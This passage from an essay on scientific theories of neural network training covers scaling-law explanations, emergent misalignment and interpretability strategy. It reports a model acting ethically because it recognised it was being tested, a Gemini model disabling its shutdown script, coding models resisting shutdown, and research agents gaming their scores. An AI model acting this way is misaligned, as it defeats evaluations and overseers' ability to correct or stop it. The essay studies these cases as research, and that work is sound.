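- humble, stating clearly what it cannot describe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi study explanations of what happens inside a trained network. For them, an explanation must at least concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. They then compare explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties they take to be signs of truth. They collect about a dozen from Kuhn, Bayesian statistics, Hempel and Oppenheim's emphasis on laws, and the physicist David Deutsch. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the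 most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to fit results that contradict it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with the score

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. Suppose one gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,000, and an extra clause would raise this to 1 in 250. If we measure in bits, using logarithms to base 2, the clause gains 2 bits. If it takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 8, so the explanation is better off without it. The formula doesn't fully capture the idea, because a vague explanation might also have no small change that improves it.

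Co-explanation, another of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues, measures how well an explanation connects several observations. Suppose induction heads and a bump in the loss each have a 10 percent chance of appearing in a given stretch of training. If the two are unrelated, the chance of seeing both is 1 percent. If the heads produce the bump and nothing else does, the chance is 10 percent. The ratio between these chances is 10, and the co-explanation is the logarithm of that ratio. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that research on circuits does well on accuracy and causal detail, but poorly on connecting one circuit with another and on finding general laws.

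| | Kuhn | Simon and colleagues | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with results | Accuracy, which may be qualitative | Predictive | Accuracy on known data, fruitfulness on new data |
| Breadth | Scope | Comprehensive | Unification and co-explanation |
| Simplicity | Brings order to separate phenomena | Intuitive | Few parts or a short description |
| Mathematics | Not required | Required | Formulas for most virtues, but not required of the explanation |
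| Practical use | Not on the list | Required | One kind of fruitfulness |
| Stated limits | Not on the list | Required | Not on the list |

The three lists are broadly consistent on the first three rows. They differ on mathematics partly because they have different purposes. The claim that "the model is playing a malicious character" is hard to write as an equation, but it can still be a causal claim with testable consequences. Simon and colleagues accept this. They compare their own project to physics and the study of circuits and features to biology, and expect the two to help each other.

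The two newer lists treat usefulness differently. Simon and colleagues want a theory to be useful because engineers need it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness as a sign that an explanation applies beyond the case it was built for. Inoculation prompting showed that a method can be useful even when its first explanation is wrong, so usefulness is good evidence for an explanation only when the explanation predicted it.

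The requirement to state limits is the most valuable addition to Kuhn's list. Without it, the criterion of scope favours theories that claim more, and it is easy to claim too much in a field with so many partial results. When researchers state where a theory stops working, they also show critics where to test it.

### Why the loss falls as a power law

The Chinchilla formula describes how loss falls as a model grows, with an exponent α of about 0.34, but does not explain why. Simon and colleagues list several explanations and propose a decisive test: predicting the exponents from first principles. Three of the explanations make quite different predictions.

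Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. Photographs of a turning cup contain thousands of pixels, but if only the angle changes, a single number determines them all, so the data have dimension 1. Suppose a network with N parameters can divide data of dimension d into about N patches. Each patch is then about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network draws a flat approximation to a smooth curve within each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss squares the error again, which gives

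loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

so α should be 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this with small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could vary the dimension. Applying the theory to text is harder, because there is no agreed value of d. An exponent of 0.34 implies that d is about 12. The exponent of 0.076 in OpenAI's scaling law of 2020 implies about 53. The two exponents aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI's formula had no separate term for the loss that always remains, but a theory can't predict the right exponent until people agree on how to measure it.

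Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the share of tokens that need skill number k is proportional to k^(−(1+α)). After learning n skills, the network still lacks the rarer ones, and adding up their shares gives a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, α is also the exponent for model size. A skill also needs some minimum number of examples, so the number of skills that a model can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for data should be

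β = α/(1 + α)

This relates two numbers that researchers have measured separately. With the published Chinchilla value of α = 0.34, β should be 0.25, which is close to the published 0.28. But the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, while under the theory β is always smaller than α. So whether the theory passes this test depends on which fit is right. Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on artificial tasks and also sorted a language model's predictions into apparent skills. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law with an exponent compatible with the theory, a result they called tentative.

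The third explanation relies on superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue that this interference causes much of the loss. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling a model's width halves the interference. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m, and they found that it does for a wide range of data structures in a toy model and approximately in open language models. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count N grows as m³, so the exponent for model size is 1/3, close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

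Superposition is the hardest of the three theories to vary, because it fixes the exponent for width at 1. The other two each contain a number (d or the steepness of the skill frequencies) that researchers can choose to match any exponent, unless they measure it independently. The skills account has wider scope, because it also offers a reason why particular abilities appear suddenly.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test that Simon and colleagues set, though it concerns the amount of data rather than the size of the model. It starts from two measurable facts about text. The statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−δ). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).

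A model that trains on P tokens can estimate these connections only with a random error of about P^(−1/2). It can't use a connection weaker than that error, so the greatest distance it can use grows as P^(1/(2δ)). Putting this distance into the second rule gives

loss above its limit ∝ P^(−γ/(2δ))

If δ were 1, for example, a hundred times more data would let the model use context ten times further back. With γ = 0.325, which Cagnetta and colleagues measured for a collection of simple children's stories, the excess loss would then fall by slightly more than half.

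The theory predicts the exponent without a constant adjusted to make it fit. The predicted exponents agreed well with those of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles, where γ was 0.265. The theory also made a new prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted, that the learning curves for different context lengths would fall on a single curve after rescaling, and they approximately did.

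Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from models they had already trained, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. This weakens the evidence because it uses one part of the training results to predict another, although γ came out the same for different architectures. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

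The theory covers only data, so it doesn't settle which of the three accounts is right about model size. Cagnetta and colleagues report that in 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in models trained on artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. So the unequal skill frequencies in the skills account can't be the only source of power laws, though they could still be the source in ordinary text.

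Researchers could separate the three accounts with artificial data whose dimension and skill frequencies they can set independently:

| Change | Data dimension | Discrete skills | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dimension of the data only | Exponent falls | Exponent stays the same | Exponent stays the same |
| Make all skills equally common | Exponent stays the same | Loss falls in a straight line, not as a power law | Loss still falls as 1/width |
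| Add width without adding depth | Exponent for N stays the same | Exponent for N stays the same | Exponent for N rises from 1/3 to 1/2 |

The last test needs models deep enough that extra layers make little difference, because too little depth also raises the loss. Each account may also be right about a different kind of data, or several causes may contribute at once. If so, the exponents should change between settings in a way that is predictable from the table.

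### Why narrow training spreads

Researchers have offered two explanations of emergent misalignment, the broad malice that a model can develop after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona that the model had already learned from villains and abusive writers in its pretraining text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's features before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misalignment and could be used to predict which models would show it.

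The other explanation is that behaving badly everywhere is easier to learn than behaving badly on one subject. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues support this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, and the model then learned to give bad advice on one subject only. Without the penalty, training did not find this narrow solution. The general solution reached a lower loss and was less affected by small changes.

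A small calculation shows how ease of learning could produce the effect. Suppose a model's preference for insecure code is 3u + v, where u is a change that makes it malicious on every subject and v is a change that affects only code. Both start at zero, and training has to bring the total to 6. Each step of gradient descent changes u three times as much as v, so training ends with u = 1.8 and v = 0.6. The general change supplies 5.4 of the 6, and it also affects answers on every other subject. A penalty on changes to those other answers would hold u near zero, so v would have to supply nearly all of the 6.

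This calculation doesn't explain why u is multiplied by 3. The persona account can explain this, since pretraining may have built a strong "malicious character" direction that a small change could activate. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and they conflict only on whether the general solution would still be easier in a model without such a persona.

To find out, researchers could remove text featuring malicious characters from one model's pretraining data and an equal amount of randomly chosen text from another's, then fine-tune both models on insecure code. If the persona is responsible, the first model should show much less broad misalignment than the second, and the general solution should lose most of its advantage over the narrow one. If the general solution is easier for some other reason, both models should become misaligned to a similar degree.

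Existing results are only suggestive. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models pretrained on text selected to encourage good behaviour. This is weak evidence against the persona account, because adding good examples may not remove the villains. However, removing a persona direction throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment far more than removing a random direction did, which shows that the persona contributes when it is available. This result doesn't show whether broad misalignment would return through a different direction if training continued for longer without the persona direction. If it did, ease would be the better explanation.

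Both accounts are easy to adjust to fit the results if researchers apply them only afterwards. A researcher who sees that a model trained on dangerous sports has become reckless in general can attribute this to a "reckless persona", or can say that the general solution was "easier" to learn, which could be said of any behaviour that spread. To test the persona account, researchers have to name the persona before fine-tuning, as they do in the persona-vector method. Testing the other account requires measuring how hard the general and narrow solutions are to learn before anyone checks whether the behaviour has spread. The most informative datasets would be those for which the two accounts lead to different predictions, such as one where the general solution is easy to learn but matches no persona the model already has.

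## Objections to making human understanding the standard

Every test of an explanation so far has been based on the assumption that a person should be able to understand why training produces a behaviour. Many researchers think this standard is too demanding, or is the wrong one. Some say that engineering works well enough without a theory, and others that language models are too complicated to have a useful one. People who work on safety often add that they don't have time to find out whether one is possible. The most recent objection is that AI systems that carry out research themselves may produce fixes that work but that nobody can explain.

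### Engineering without a theory

Simon and colleagues want a theory of training, but they concede most of the facts behind the engineers' objection. Developers found their training methods largely by trial and error, and theory plays little part in their daily work. Much of the last decade's progress came from researchers competing on shared benchmarks. Thousands of people can try different ideas on a benchmark and keep whatever scores best, without needing to know why it works. If a model has a fault, its developer can add a test for it and try again.

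Biderman and colleagues don't deny that this works, but they object that it improves models "locally and opaquely", so developers can't anticipate failures or infer much from a success at one model size about the next. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault, but in a product with ten million conversations a day, it will occur about a thousand times daily. The developer can run bigger tests, but only for faults she has thought of. With an account of how training produces the fault, she could work out which conversations to test. But if the fault is as harmless as OpenAI's goblins, she can wait for users to complain.

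So engineering is enough for faults that show up quickly, do little harm and are easy to correct. For other faults, the two approaches could be compared fairly. Before each new generation of models, theorists could register the faults they expect from the training set-up, and testers could record what their usual methods find. If the theorists never named an important fault that the testers had missed, the engineers would be right. The closest existing test is the survey in which experts failed to foresee emergent misalignment, and it counts against existing theory as much as against engineering.

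### Whether networks are too complex

Simon and colleagues are encouraged that nothing about training is hidden. We know the update rule exactly, and can record every weight, activation and gradient. An earlier paper by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), examines the common belief that such access makes networks easier to understand. It uses computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

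The problem is to find a circuit, a set of components that is enough to produce a given behaviour. A network with 20 components has about a million possible sets, and one with 100 components has about 10³⁰. A clever method might avoid checking them all, but *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij) reports proofs that an "intrinsic and irreducible" obstacle remains even if researchers have a complete map of the network and can observe and change every part. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses many versions of the problem for simple layered networks. It finds many of them intractable, which means that, on a widely believed assumption, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Accepting approximate answers often doesn't help, although some more modest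 questions are tractable.

These are serious results, but they concern the worst case. Finding the lowest-energy shape is also intractable in standard simplified models of proteins. Yet real proteins fold quickly, and AI systems predict the shapes of many of them well, partly because evolution has kept proteins that fold reliably. Training may likewise produce networks that are easier to analyse than the worst case. Researchers could test this by measuring how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the networks people actually train. The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found among induction heads is one sign that the work could be hard.

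A theory of training also doesn't have to find circuits if coarse statistics of the whole network are enough. Simon and colleagues point to regularities that persist across large changes in design, such as image generators with quite different architectures producing nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But they acknowledge that how similar two networks seem internally depends on how researchers compare them.

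Sceptics also ask why anyone should expect a theory now, when competent people have spent decades looking for one. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, so there are many new phenomena to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They don't expect to explain a whole language model soon, but for now hope for "local theories" of its parts, such as the rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width. That rule is useful, but it is weak evidence for an elaborate theory, because simple arithmetic on one hidden unit gives the same exponent.

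### Whether the theory is about the wrong thing

Some critics think a theory is possible but that theorists have studied networks and training algorithms when they should have studied the data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the training labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. The same networks, trained with the same algorithm on the true labels, do well on new pictures, so the difference must come from the data. Because theories of learning replace text with something much simpler, these critics think they explain little about the largest language models.

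The no-free-lunch theorem supports the critics. Suppose a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of eight inputs, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. If every possible rule is equally likely, either guess about the eighth has a 50 percent chance of being right. A learner can do better only if real rules have some structure.

The same example shows why data can't be the whole explanation. A table that stores the seven answers can't supply the eighth, however orderly the rule is. Something in the learner has to use that order, so Simon and colleagues conclude that we need a theory of how a network learns from data as well as a theory of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues combine the two on a small scale, using two statistics of text to predict how fast the loss falls.

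Researchers could test the critics' claim by using such a theory to forecast the results of large training runs, first with a better description of the training text and then with a better description of the training algorithm. If only the better description of the text improved the forecasts, theorists should spend more time on data.

### Safety work that cannot wait

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and his colleagues, explains why. The team wants its work to help within about ten years, and gives special weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) will arrive in two to five years. The team now judges projects by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current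 models that stand in for problems with future ones.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024 it tried to make the autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately, but could not say what a smaller error would be good for. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would work better than other classifiers on unfamiliar data, and testing showed this was mostly false. The team still finds the features useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

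Google DeepMind takes its main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a direction in the model's activations for this awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and the simple direction worked better than sparse autoencoders. The team thinks it unlikely but possible that the direction itself contains something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it.

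In another case, the team needed no access to the network's internals. A Gemini model was solving a series of mathematics problems and found out that it would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They had explained the behaviour and tested the explanation with little effort. The explanation covers what triggered the behaviour in the finished model, but not why training had produced a model that put the mathematics first. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

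Leo Gao defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares a fix that nobody understands to repairing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to have one that lasts, or at least to get some warning before it fails. Gao also argues that ambitious work can be tested objectively. Researchers can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 the best-known circuit for a simple behaviour had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though it does this by training new models that are easier to interpret. A commenter on the essay thinks full human understanding is unattainable, because answering even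 one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer.

Other critics worry about how proxy tasks affect research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones that never look inside the model, so work survives because it scored well rather than because it produced understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin explaining in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that basic science may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it. The team also allows proxy tasks about understanding, such as testing a prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out false.

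Biderman and colleagues largely agree with the pragmatists on that last point. They accept that developers often need quick fixes, and want research on training to supplement them. The two sides still disagree about how to divide people and money, and past results are a poor guide to that. Suppose a practical project has a 50 percent chance of producing one unit of benefit, while a basic one has a 1 percent chance of producing 100 units. The basic project is worth twice as much on average, yet there is an 82 percent chance that twenty basic projects like it will all produce nothing.

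Gao's claim about which methods last would be easier to check. Researchers could list today's safety methods, record how well the explanation for each predicts the results of new experiments, and see which methods still work on the next few generations of models. If the well-explained methods lasted no longer than the others, the urgency of safety would be a reason to side with the pragmatists.

### Automated researchers

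A further objection is that people may not need to do the understanding. AI systems could form the hypotheses and run the experiments, and on this view it doesn't matter whether a person can follow the reasoning as long as the process reliably produces better models. The best evidence for this view is about fixing faults in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and for each fault they worked on a small open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

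Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. To test an idea, an agent wrote a short paper describing the method, had another AI system check the code, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using any test data. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each one it calculated

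(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall result was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closed 50 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 8 percent on a third, it scored 27 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 36. A method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

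For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly appeared in longer simulated conversations. In a separate early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 devised about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 percent on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

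Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The contest favoured the agents, who could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the researchers submitted one idea without seeing any results. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would appear about 5 points better than average. Chen and colleagues therefore see the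 result as a reason to divide the work, rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

A check of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39 of them. In most of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by luck, and none produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Research that no benchmark can score is a harder problem, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave a developer confident that an unsafe model was safe.

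### A fix that no person can explain

For each method, the agent wrote a short paper describing it and the reasons for trying it, and had to finish the paper before seeing the result. This prevents the agent from inventing a justification afterwards, but it doesn't show that the stated reason is why the method worked. The study was not designed to test whether it was, or to explain why the original training had made the models flatter or deceive people.

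By Laudan's measure such a fix is still progress, because it solves a problem. We also gain knowledge in Bird's sense if careful tests show that it works. But nobody yet has explanatory understanding of the fault, and people may wrongly think they do. In a 2024 *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do. Scientists may also think they are exploring every hypothesis, not just those that suit the tools. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98 percent of the methods against sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Someone who saw only a rising score might not realise how narrow the search had been.

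A defender of automated research could reply that scientists have long relied on others to understand what they themselves don't. In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors and argued that none of them had all the evidence for its result. Perhaps the knowledge belonged to the group. If a group of people can understand something that none of its members fully understands, a group of people and machines might do so too.

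That reply has some force, but in Hardwig's example each part of the work had someone who could explain it and answer objections. A closer comparison is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, which used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could comfortably check by hand. Mathematicians understood why those cases were sufficient, and other people could write new programs to check them. Similarly, people would have to understand the implications of an automated researcher's account of training well enough to choose an experiment that could prove it wrong. On safety, Simon and colleagues argue that people need a theory they can follow unless they trust AI systems to police themselves.

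Automated researchers could supply explanations as well as fixes if their score depended on it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to forecast the faults of the next generation of models from information about earlier ones. Researchers could also ask agents to predict the effects of changing the data, the model's size or the training algorithm, and then run those experiments. An agent that kept predicting correctly where simple baselines failed would have captured something about how training works, whether or not we call that understanding.

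We could test whether the agent's account of a fault gives people any understanding by showing it to one group, showing an equally fluent but false account to a second, and giving a third only the recipe. Everyone would then forecast the results of new training runs and say how confident they were. If the group with the true account forecast more accurately than the other two, the account would have given them some of the agent's understanding. If both accounts raised confidence and neither raised accuracy, people would have the illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe.
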